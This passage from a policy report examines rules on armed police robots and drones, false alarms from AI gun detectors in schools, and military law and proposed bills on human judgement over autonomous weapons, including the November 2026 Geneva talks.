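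Federal aviation rules also prohibit flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon. Guariglia told 404 Media that he did not see how armed police drones could be legal, but he worried that regulators had already relaxed other drone rules for the police.

### Bills in New York and Massachusetts

In April 2026, New York City council member Jennifer Gutierrez proposed a ban on armed police robots. The bill would also prohibit using any robot in a way likely to injure someone, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. City police policy already bans armed robots, but a policy is easier to change than a law. The bill does not apply to drones, which are the machines companies are now most eager to sell for use in shootings.

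Two bills in the New York legislature take competing approaches to armed police robots. *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) would ban them, as well as unarmed police robots that might injure someone. Versions of it have been before the legislature since 2021. Another bill would ban armed robots for civilians but exempt the police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

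Massachusetts has gone furthest towards a detailed law. *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (H.5444), a 2026 Massachusetts House bill, would make it a crime to own or operate an armed robot or drone, with at least 18 months in custody for a first offence. Police could still use one to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property "when there is an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury".

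Under the text that the House committee approved in May, the second exception lets police use a robot to attack only property. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* describes the exception more broadly, as covering emergencies with imminent threats. Police could use the robot to blow open a door and reach a gunman, but not to kill him. Police in Maine have twice destroyed property this way during standoffs without seriously injuring anyone, according to Carpenter.

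The police would be aiming at property, but they might know that the explosion was likely to kill the gunman or a hostage on the other side of the door. The bill does not limit how much foreseeable harm the explosion may cause or how close people may be to it. The exception would be safer if it required police to find out who is in range, unless the delay would lead to more deaths. The bill also exempts the Massachusetts National Guard completely, so the ban might not stop a governor from sending soldiers with an armed robot.

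H.5444 would also make it a crime to use any robot to physically restrain someone. Using a robot to pin a gunman against a wall until officers arrived would probably break this rule, even if the robot were unarmed and nobody got hurt.

Supporters of the legislation were worried about criminals as well as police. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that, in the House debate, Representative Day mentioned a Tennessee man who had planned to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb. Boston Dynamics, whose robot dogs several police forces use, also backed the legislation.

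The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, but the legislature's formal session ended on 31 July 2026 with no reported vote in the Senate. The law firm Mintz (2026) had suggested that the Senate might add the ban to an economic development bill, which the Senate passed on 23 July. The highlights in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) include rules for AI companies but nothing on armed robots.

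H.5444 probably had not become law by 30 November. On that day Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, wrote that no laws protected Americans from armed police drones and robots. He was exaggerating, since according to the ACLU, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin had banned armed drones years earlier, but he is unlikely to have missed a new ban in Massachusetts. The Senate can still pass the bill in an informal session before the term ends in January 2027, but a single member can block it there by objecting.

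### Who authorises force and who identifies the target

The rules and proposals differ most clearly on who may authorise force. They contain much less about bystanders or software that identifies the target.

| Rule or proposal | Who may authorise force | May AI identify the target? | Are bystanders mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US constitutional cases | The officer, with court review afterwards | Not addressed | Mainly as people to protect from the suspect |
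| UN Basic Principles | Police, under national rules | Not addressed | Yes, in the rules on warnings and less-lethal weapons |
| Policing Project rules | Nobody, for force by robot | Human operators decide how the robot treats people | Yes, in the reasons for the ban |
| San Francisco draft, 2022 | First or second in command | Not addressed | As people to protect |
| New Orleans draft, June 2026 | Superintendent approves weapons in writing | No live face recognition; still images allowed for some crimes | Not in the weapons rule |
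| New Orleans rule, July 2026 | Nobody, for armed drones | No face recognition on French Quarter drones, police say | Not in the weapons rule |
| New York City bill | Nobody, for robots; drones excluded | None reported | None reported |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Nobody, against people; police may destroy property | Not addressed | Only as people under threat |

KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday* (2026) reports that the police board was due to vote in November 2026 on a policy for the city's new police drones. The policy prohibits weapons and allows facial recognition only if the board adopts a further policy. In Atlanta, council member Liliana Bakhtiari has introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act because she is concerned about AI in policing and the military, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders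 debate* (2026).

A department could follow St. Louis's limit on facial recognition and still give its pilots a program that wrongly marks a security guard as the gunman, because software can label people as "armed" without identifying them.

Isaacs and colleagues point out that the same robot may need a person's commands for one task and do another by itself. Rules that classify robots as either remote-controlled or autonomous can miss this. A rule about human control should therefore cover identifying the target as well as firing the shot.

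The Policing Project comes closest to this. It wants human operators to decide how a robot interacts with people, and the robot to record their commands automatically. The record would be more useful if it also included the software's advice and how long the operator looked before acting. Investigators could then tell whether the operator made his own judgement or just accepted the software's label.

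## How often the wrong person is hit

No police force has yet published a record of how often officers acting on AI advice kill the wrong person. There is a longer record of officers acting without AI, who hit bystanders mainly through stray bullets and mistaken identity. An AI system could reduce one of these errors without affecting the other.

### How often police bullets miss

A 2008 review of the New York police's firearms training by RAND, a research organisation, found that about 18% of officers' bullets hit the intended person in gunfights from 1998 to 2006, and about 30% did when the person didn't fire back. *Hitting (or Missing) the Mark*, a later study by Donner and Popovich, found a hit rate of about 35% in Dallas.

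The New York figures are old, and the department is slow to publish newer reports. It posted its 2024 report online only around the start of 2026. Amsterdam News (2026) described a sharp rise in the use of force in 2024, but most police force involves no gunfire, so the rise does not show whether officers' aim changed.

Even when the hit rate is low, most bullets that miss the target hit nobody. The danger to bystanders depends on how many people are nearby and what is behind the target. On 24 August 2012 a man shot a former colleague dead near the Empire State Building and walked off along a crowded pavement. When two officers approached, he pointed a pistol at them. They fired 16 times from a few steps away and killed him, and their bullets and fragments wounded nine pedestrians. All nine survived, and the man might have killed someone else, so firing may have been the least harmful choice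 the officers had.

In September 2024, police officers in a Brooklyn subway station followed a man who had a knife and hadn't paid his fare. They shot him, two passengers and a fellow officer, and one of the passengers suffered a serious head wound. A man with a knife is dangerous only to people he can reach, so the officers may have had time to move the passengers away before shooting.

The United States has no complete national count of bystanders shot by police, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate. A steadier weapon, perhaps one mounted on a robot, might well miss less often than a frightened officer. But better aim makes it more important to identify the right person, because anyone police target by mistake is then less likely to survive.

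A false report of a gun and a stray bullet can both contribute to the same death. In December 2021, Los Angeles police went to a clothing shop where a man was attacking customers. At least one caller had reported a gun, but the man had a heavy bicycle lock. An officer fired three rifle shots and killed him. One bullet bounced off the floor, went through the wall of a changing room and killed Valentina Orellana-Peralta, a 14-year-old who was hiding there with her mother. The city's police commission later found the first shot justified but not the other two.

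### People whom police mistook for the attacker

On 22 July 2005 London police killed Jean Charles de Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician, on an underground train at Stockwell station. The day before, four men had tried and failed to set off bombs on the city's transport network, two weeks after other bombers had killed 52 people. Police linked one of the suspects to an address in the block of flats where de Menezes lived, and watched the building. The officer watching the door was relieving himself when de Menezes came out, and didn't film him. De Menezes took a bus, got off at a station that turned out to be closed and got back on, which looked to the officers following him like an attempt to lose them.

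The surveillance team never firmly identified Jean Charles de Menezes as the suspect, but the armed officers who arrived at the station believed that it had. They thought he was about to blow up the train, and shot him seven times in the head. The Independent Police Complaints Commission, which investigated the killing, found that the police had failed seriously, both in how they passed on information and in not stopping him before he reached the station. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaking health and safety law. No individual officer faced charges. At the inquest the next year, the coroner ruled out a verdict of unlawful killing. The jurors rejected the claim that an officer had shouted "armed police" and returned an open verdict.

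On 22 November 2018, a gunman wounded two people at a shopping mall in Hoover, Alabama. Emantic Bradford, who was 21, drew his own gun and ran towards the scene. A police officer with only seconds to decide thought Bradford had fired the shots and was about to kill one of the wounded. The officer shot Bradford from behind, killing him. Police first announced that they had killed the gunman, then admitted the next day that they probably hadn't. The man later charged with the mall shooting was arrested in Georgia a week after it. Alabama's attorney general concluded in 2019 that the officer had acted reasonably, and brought no charges.

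On 21 June 2021 a man killed a police officer in Arvada, Colorado, and fetched a rifle from his truck. Johnny Hurley shot the man with a handgun and then picked up the rifle. Another officer, watching from inside a nearby building, thought Hurley might be a second gunman and killed him. The district attorney called Hurley a hero but found the officer's belief reasonable and declined to prosecute.

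These findings are about guilt, so they don't measure how often police make mistakes, because an officer can act reasonably and still kill the wrong person. Anyone comparing officers with a machine should therefore count all mistaken shootings, including lawful ones.

Fachner and Carter's 2015 review for the US Justice Department provides a rough human baseline. It examined police shootings in Philadelphia from 2007 to 2013. In about 15% of them the suspect was unarmed, and in about half of those the officer had mistaken something harmless, such as a phone or a hand movement, for a threat. Such mistakes therefore made up about 7% of all the shootings. This figure leaves out people like Bradford and Hurley, who had guns but weren't attackers. Most police shootings are also nothing like an active shooting, where the rate could be higher or lower.

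Software that recognises guns might have helped some of the people in the Philadelphia cases, but it would have made little difference in the other three. It would have correctly labelled Bradford and Hurley "armed", which was the fact that misled the officers. In London the police feared a hidden bomb, so the software would have had no visible weapon to detect.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

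On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting for a lift home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a system that searches the school's camera images for guns, sent an alert, and police arrived with guns drawn. Allen told a local television station that they made him kneel and handcuffed him (quoted in Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). They then searched him and found no weapon.

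Police responded to the software's false alert after people had already cancelled it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and school safety staff and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, who didn't know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the officer assigned to the school, who called the local police station because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, looking for "a suspicious person with a weapon".

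Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. The Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image, which could have hidden the text message cancelling the alert. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained in person, but the school system had no attendance records to prove it.

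At Kenwood, as at Stockwell, someone had good reason to doubt the identification, but the armed officers were never told. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers questioning the alert only after they arrived. When a reviewer cancels an alert, the system should therefore remove it from every screen immediately, and dispatchers should check an alert's status before sending anyone.

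The inspector general also found that the software had reacted more to the position and angle of Allen's hand than to the bag. A company spokesperson blamed the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image. Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that Omnilert analyzes objects and not a person's race. But software can make more mistakes about one group even without information about race, for example if it was trained on few clear images of dark-skinned hands. To settle the question, investigators would have to compare false alarm rates between groups. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which no test of the software could answer.

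Four students have since sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. They claim that at least six patrol cars came and that officers handcuffed and searched them without explaining why, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) also describes four teenagers at the picnic tables that evening. A false alarm about one person can endanger everyone nearby.

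### What schools and researchers have measured

Baltimore County had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and staff needed to tell the police about fewer than 1% of them. If staff missed no real guns, at least 99 alerts in 100 were false or harmless. A school can tolerate this if someone checks each alert and the cancellations get through, but such alerts could not safely be used to direct a weapon.

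Scanners at school entrances also produce false alerts. In Baltimore City, which has a separate school system, 14,000 pupils a day walk through scanners made by Evolv, and about 30% of entries set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all of these roughly 4,200 daily alerts are for things such as laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year, and partway through the next they had found one BB gun. School officials think the scanners deter pupils from bringing weapons. That may be true, but the count would also be low if hardly any pupils had planned to bring one. A false alert at a school entrance usually leads to a bag search, so these errors are less dangerous than Omnilert's.

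Human review doesn't catch every false detection. A Florida middle school went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, another camera system, flagged a pupil's clarinet as a gun. The company's analysts check each detection before anyone calls the school or the police, but Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed. In a message to parents, the principal warned about pretending to have a weapon, so the pupil may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

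Detectors also miss guns. In January 2025 a pupil fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding another pupil before he killed himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that Omnilert's detection software was running, but the gun was out of view of every camera it was using. Even an immediate alert would probably have come too late, because the shooting ended before anyone could have reached the cafeteria.

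The systems do find some real weapons. One district's detector identified six real firearms, according to *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), an article in a security trade magazine. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Counting fake guns as successes is reasonable for a system that prompts a closer look, but an officer who shoots a harmless boy with a toy gun has shot the wrong person.

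Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial detector works in schools or elsewhere. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how they perform in the real world.

Laboratory results look much better than the school figures, partly because so many of the test images contain guns. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tested a new detector on 2,191 images not used to train it. The detector found 90.2% of the weapons, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. Only 444 of the images had no weapon. If each of the others contained one weapon, the detector made about 95 false detections, or roughly 4 for every 100 images. At that rate, a million images with one gun among them would produce more than 40,000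 false alarms. The full system should do better because it uses a stricter filter and requires consistent detections across several video frames. The developers ran the test themselves, so it wasn't independent.

Moving to a different building can also ruin a system's accuracy. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audited software that looks for unusual events in surveillance video. When researchers trained it on one collection of videos and tested it on another, it did no better than guessing. Set to catch 90% of the unusual frames, it typically raised about 32,000 false alarms an hour. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so the software was flagging nearly all of them. The audit tested general-purpose software, not commercial gun detectors such as Omnilert or ZeroEyes, so its numbers don't apply to them. A police department should still ask for tests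 on its own cameras, in its own buildings. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals, then switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

All of these systems raise alarms. No public field data show how often an AI-assisted system leads police to use lethal force against the wrong person. The explosive drones in Haiti have killed bystanders, but pilots choose the targets on live video, so those deaths can't show how accurate targeting software would be.

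### Why an accurate detector can still be mostly wrong

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when real guns or attackers are rare enough. The two invented examples below use two terms. *Sensitivity* is the share of real guns or attackers that the software flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless scenes or people that it flags by mistake.

| | Cameras on ordinary days | A confirmed attack |
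|---|---|---|
| What the software checks | 1,000,000 scenes | 500 people |
| What it should find | 1 gun | 1 attacker |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected correct flags | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Expected false flags | about 100 | about 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 6 |

The software in the second example makes mistakes 100 times as often, yet its flags are much more likely to be right, because police already know that one of the 500 people is an attacker. A detector can therefore look less reliable on ordinary days than it would be during an attack. But five out of six people it flags would still be innocent. By the earlier arithmetic, a strict utilitarian with no other evidence should shoot at a flagged person only if they expect a real attacker to kill more than five others.

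Police also need manufacturers to give the false-positive rate for a whole incident, not only for single images. If software checks each person once a second and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless person at each check, it will flag about 63% of harmless people within 100 seconds, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, the total would be lower, because a phone that looks like a gun in one frame will often look like one in the next.

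Even a perfect gun detector wouldn't distinguish an attacker from other armed people. Suppose the 500 people include an attacker, an armed security guard and a customer who has drawn a gun to fight back. The detector would correctly flag all three, but only one is the attacker. An officer can't identify the attacker by checking again for a gun, since all three have one. He needs to know who is shooting at whom, which he might learn from a witness, earlier video or a guard who answers when the officer calls out.

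### The error rate a system would have to show

The acceptable error rate depends on what police do with the advice. If officers use a flag only to decide which corridor to search first, a system that is right one time in six could save lives, because they lose perhaps half a minute on a wrong flag. They still have to approach the person as probably innocent. If they treat the flag as a reason to stay outside and fire from a machine, a mistake kills a bystander, and the officers are safer partly because they have shifted the danger onto bystanders.

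For that second use, the software should be compared with trained officers who enter the same scene without it. A perfect officer would be an unfair standard, and the 18% hit rate would make no sense as one because it measures aim. The comparison should count everyone wrongly shot, whether they were misidentified or hit by a shot meant for someone else, as well as people the attacker kills while police delay. If this total is no higher with the machine, officers can become safer without making bystanders worse off. If the machine's weapon is more likely to hit people nearby, the machine has to identify people more accurately than officers do to make up for it.

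For want of a better figure, this comparison assumes that officers shoot the wrong person 7% of the time, as in the rough Philadelphia calculation. To match them in the crowd of 500 without any human check, software with 99% sensitivity could wrongly flag at most about 1 harmless person in 6,700, but the software in the example wrongly flags 1 in 100.

The software can be less accurate if an officer also judges for himself whether the person is an attacker. If he recognises 95% of attackers and mistakes 5% of harmless people for attackers, the software could wrongly flag about 1 harmless person in 350 and the two together would still match the 7%. If he simply believes the software's label, his check adds nothing and the limit goes back to 1 in 6,700. His check also adds little if the same thing, such as a rescuer's gun, fools both him and the software.

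Police should want an error rate lower than 7%, but they would need evidence even to show that a system matches it. To be 95% confident that a system's advice leads to the wrong person being shot less than 7% of the time, testers would need about 42 realistic trials ending in a decision to shoot, with no mistakes. For an error rate below 1%, they would need about 300. Active-shooter attacks are too rare to provide that many. Departments would need unannounced drills like those that would best test Florida's school drones, but in several buildings and with armed guards, replica guns and people holding phones. Officers would have to do the same drills without the software. The error rate should also hold separately for dark-skinned and light-skinned people, since a low average can hide a much higher one for one group.

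No published test of a gun detector comes close to this. Until one does, police have grounds to use such software to decide where to look, but not to treat its identification of a person as justification for putting bystanders at greater risk to protect officers.

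## Military rules on human judgement and risk to soldiers

The law of war directly addresses how carefully soldiers must check a target before they attack it, a question most police rules leave out. It is much less clear about how much danger soldiers must accept to make that check. Newer rules and proposals cover how much of the decision software may take over.

### The duty to take feasible precautions

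The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians
- call off an attack if the harm to civilians is likely to be excessive
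- warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it.

Under the protocol, harm is excessive if it is out of proportion to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". As Sloane points out, commanders must therefore weigh civilian losses against military gains, although the two have no common unit.

Precautions and proportionality are separate duties. Suppose an army could kill an enemy general by bombing a house, but the bomb would also kill two civilians inside. Even if those two deaths would be proportionate, the army must wait for the civilians to leave if it can do so without losing the chance to kill the general.

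The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Many governments define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. This definition lets commanders consider their soldiers' safety but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

### Whether danger to soldiers excuses a missing precaution

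The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* lets commanders decide that a precaution is not feasible because it would put their own forces in more danger or make the mission more likely to fail. The manual also lists the likely benefit to civilians as a consideration, so extra danger to soldiers doesn't automatically rule out a precaution. But it sets no minimum risk that soldiers must accept. A commander could read it as permission to avoid a slight danger to his troops by skipping a precaution that would save many civilians. That reading amounts to a very large v in the formula L = B + vO.

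A more cautious reading appears in the 1987 commentary on the protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war and helps interpret it. When governments drafted Article 57, some wanted feasibility to depend on everything relevant to the success of military operations. The commentary rejects this as too broad, because commanders could neglect their duties to civilians by citing military success in general. It relies instead on common sense and good faith, which rules out the most convenient excuses but sets no numerical threshold for what is feasible.

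Scholars also disagree about how much risk soldiers must accept to protect civilians. Luban argues that soldiers must not shift a larger danger onto civilians to spare themselves a smaller one. In *Valor's Vices* (2012), Peter Margulies denies that states have a duty to put their forces at risk. Sloane accepts that soldiers must take precautions, but leaves open how far the law can require armies to systematically risk soldiers' lives to spare civilians.

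McMahan condemned NATO's bombing campaign in Kosovo on moral grounds, but a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less critical when it reviewed the campaign's legality in 2000. It saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying too high for enemy guns to reach. Pilots still had to take practicable steps to tell military targets from civilians, and the committee thought modern technology had usually let them do so from that height. According to Sloane, it also found that military leaders could reasonably disagree about whether the strikes were proportionate.

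The committee's reasoning about technology also leaves well-equipped armies with fewer excuses for not checking targets. If soldiers can send a small unarmed drone to look through a window, they can't easily claim that checking who is inside was too dangerous. Similarly, if software labels someone as a fighter and a second camera could confirm the label in a few seconds, looking again is usually feasible.

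### Bohrer and Osiel on the three levels of command

Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, argue that the answer depends on who is making the decision. They distinguish three levels of command and give an example of each from one imaginary war:

- *Strategic:* after repeated border attacks on its soldiers, a state considers a large campaign that will probably harm more civilians than the enemy's attacks have harmed people on its own side.
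- *Operational:* a division commander has to capture a town. He can bomb the enemy's positions from the air or send troops from house to house, which is safer for the residents and more dangerous for the troops.
- *Tactical:* a company can rescue a captured soldier from a house, but an elderly couple who can't get away will probably die in the crossfire.

The first of these decisions falls under the law on going to war, which limits the overall force a state may use to defend itself, and the other two fall under the law on how to fight. Bohrer and Osiel claim that Kasher and Yadlin, Margalit and Walzer, and Luban each describe the law best at only one level. If they are right, a commander can't take a ranking that suits a government's decision to go to war and apply it to a house with two old people in it.

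The level at which a decision is made may matter. A government can estimate its losses and decide not to fight, while a company of soldiers under fire has a few minutes and the weapons it brought. Decisions at higher levels also change the options at lower ones. Bohrer and Osiel describe how NATO cut back its use of close air support in Afghanistan in 2009 and relied more on daily contact with local people. More soldiers died, and people at home pressed for withdrawal. NATO then returned to air power, and civilian casualties rose. Platoon leaders made neither decision, but both affected what their soldiers could do when someone shot at them from a rooftop.

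Under this approach, an army could defend an air strike at whichever level has the most lenient standard, because one strike can involve all three. AI-assisted systems make the levels harder to separate. Headquarters may set the software's confidence threshold, and a soldier may act on a label seconds later. It would be fairer to judge each decision by what the person making it could know. Headquarters would then answer for the error rate it accepted, and the soldier for trusting the label in those circumstances.

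### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous*.

Human judgement can come before the weapon fires, when a commander decides whether to activate it, where, for how long and against what kind of target. The directive doesn't require someone to approve each shot, because that would ban the autonomous weapons it sets out to regulate. The word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgement vary with the weapon and the situation.

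SlashGear describes two modes of the Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships. In one, the gun indicates a target and waits for permission to fire, and in the other it fires automatically. An incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide, so the captain has to decide beforehand by switching the gun to automatic. This is reasonable partly because a missile is hard to mistake for a bystander. In a crowded building, a person who authorized automatic fire an hour earlier couldn't have known which of three armed people would be the attacker.

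The military must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, before fielding it. Senior officials must review most new designs twice, before development and before fielding. Some weapons, such as supervised defensive guns that shoot down missiles, are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive them when there is an urgent military need.

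When the weapon is in use, trained operators must be able to understand its status and switch it on and off. It must stay within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions. The people who authorise or operate it must still follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. They are responsible for the results of using it, even if none of them saw the person it killed.

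### The rewrite of the directive and the fate of S.4113

The directive will probably change soon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. By late November there was no public sign of a new version.

An unpublished April revision of US targeting doctrine suggests that the Pentagon may want to give AI a larger role in targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the revision describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and perhaps to completely autonomous ones. The revision also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical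 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Whether a person initiates an attack or monitors it matters for bystanders, because a person initiating an attack needs a reason to begin, while a person monitoring one must find a reason to stop it in time.

Senator Elissa Slotkin had already introduced S.4113, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which would forbid the Defense Department to use lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". In *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), her office described this as a ban on killing without human authorisation, which is a stricter requirement than the bill contains. An operator who watches a weapon and can stop it might satisfy the bill without authorising any particular shot.

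The bill would also require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the directive "dated January 25, 2023". If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon couldn't loosen those requirements just by rewriting the directive.

The secretary of defense could waive the ban on a weapon for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that extraordinary national security circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon was no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job in the same conditions. Test results would have to include how often the weapon misidentified targets. Police would need a similar comparison with trained humans before relying on software to identify a gunman.

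The standard has two gaps. It can be applied only if someone has already documented how often human operators make mistakes, and it measures errors against what the commander intended. If a commander knowingly orders a strike that will kill ten civilians and the weapon kills exactly those ten, the weapon has made no error under the standard.

In *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her bill to become part of the annual defence policy bill. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee instead mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. At the end of August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed referral to committee as the last action on S.4113. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

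The committee's text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives more detail on what it involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise the system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses. That central record could eventually supply some of the missing evidence on mistaken identification. Under the House version, the Pentagon would be asked to update its directive and would have more freedom over the details.

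Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November. If they drop the Senate's rules, Reed may be able to try again, because he is next in line to chair the committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Meaningful control and context-appropriate judgement

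Campaigners want a stricter standard, *meaningful human control*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) proposes banning weapons that select and engage targets without it. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a weapon but cannot affect what it does afterwards has exercised judgement but has little control. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where an operator presses a button without the time or information to refuse.

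In the treaty talks, government experts have used the phrase *context-appropriate human judgement and control*, which combines both ideas but allows the requirement to vary with the situation. In drafts of their text, the experts linked the phrase to practical limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use.

None of these phrases has an agreed definition, so the results below are only likely ones.

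| | A person examines and approves each target | A person has seconds to approve the software's choice | A ship's gun fires at missiles by itself | A drone finds and attacks people by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed after tests and review |
| Meaningful human control | Allowed | Forbidden if approval is a formality | Allowed within limits | Forbidden |
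| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Allowed | Depends on the situation | Allowed within limits | Undecided |

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that even the experts' phrase may soon mean little in practice. She is concerned with AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that plan their own steps towards a goal. Militaries want to use them to combine reports from many sensors. In one of her examples, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent may detect that three cameras picked up a patch of blue like the hostage's clothes, and give a probable answer with its reasons. Older systems could do this only if someone had programmed the goal in advance.

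The agent has already decided which cameras to use, which conflicting reports to believe and what counts as enough evidence, so a commander who then orders an attack on the other trucks is relying on the agent's interpretation. Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake, at least under current and foreseeable conditions. She considers banning this but rejects a ban as unrealistic. She acknowledges that nobody outside the military knows how widespread these uses are.

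A military officer could point out that human analysts also filter and interpret information, and that no general looks at raw sensor data. But a general can question an analyst, who is accountable for the answer and may know what he left out. The officer's point is stronger if the commander can trace the agent's conclusion back to the original images and has time to look at them. Otherwise, his approval in the hostage case depends almost entirely on whether the agent was right about the blue cloth.

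### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. At the 2021 review conference, most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking the negotiations.

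The next review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a similar compromise. Members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. A group of government experts, which had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

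Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

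The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricts all others. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could therefore stay in use, but a drone that targets people could not, however accurate it was. The ban would protect people whom the software misidentifies as fighters. It would also forbid a weapon that made fewer such errors than soldiers do, so its supporters need a reason other than the error rate, such as the argument that a person must make the decision to kill.

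The Red Cross also pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, which might include the main producers of these weapons. But a treaty under the convention also binds only the countries that accept it, so negotiating by consensus has less of an advantage than it seems to.

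### Which rules apply to police

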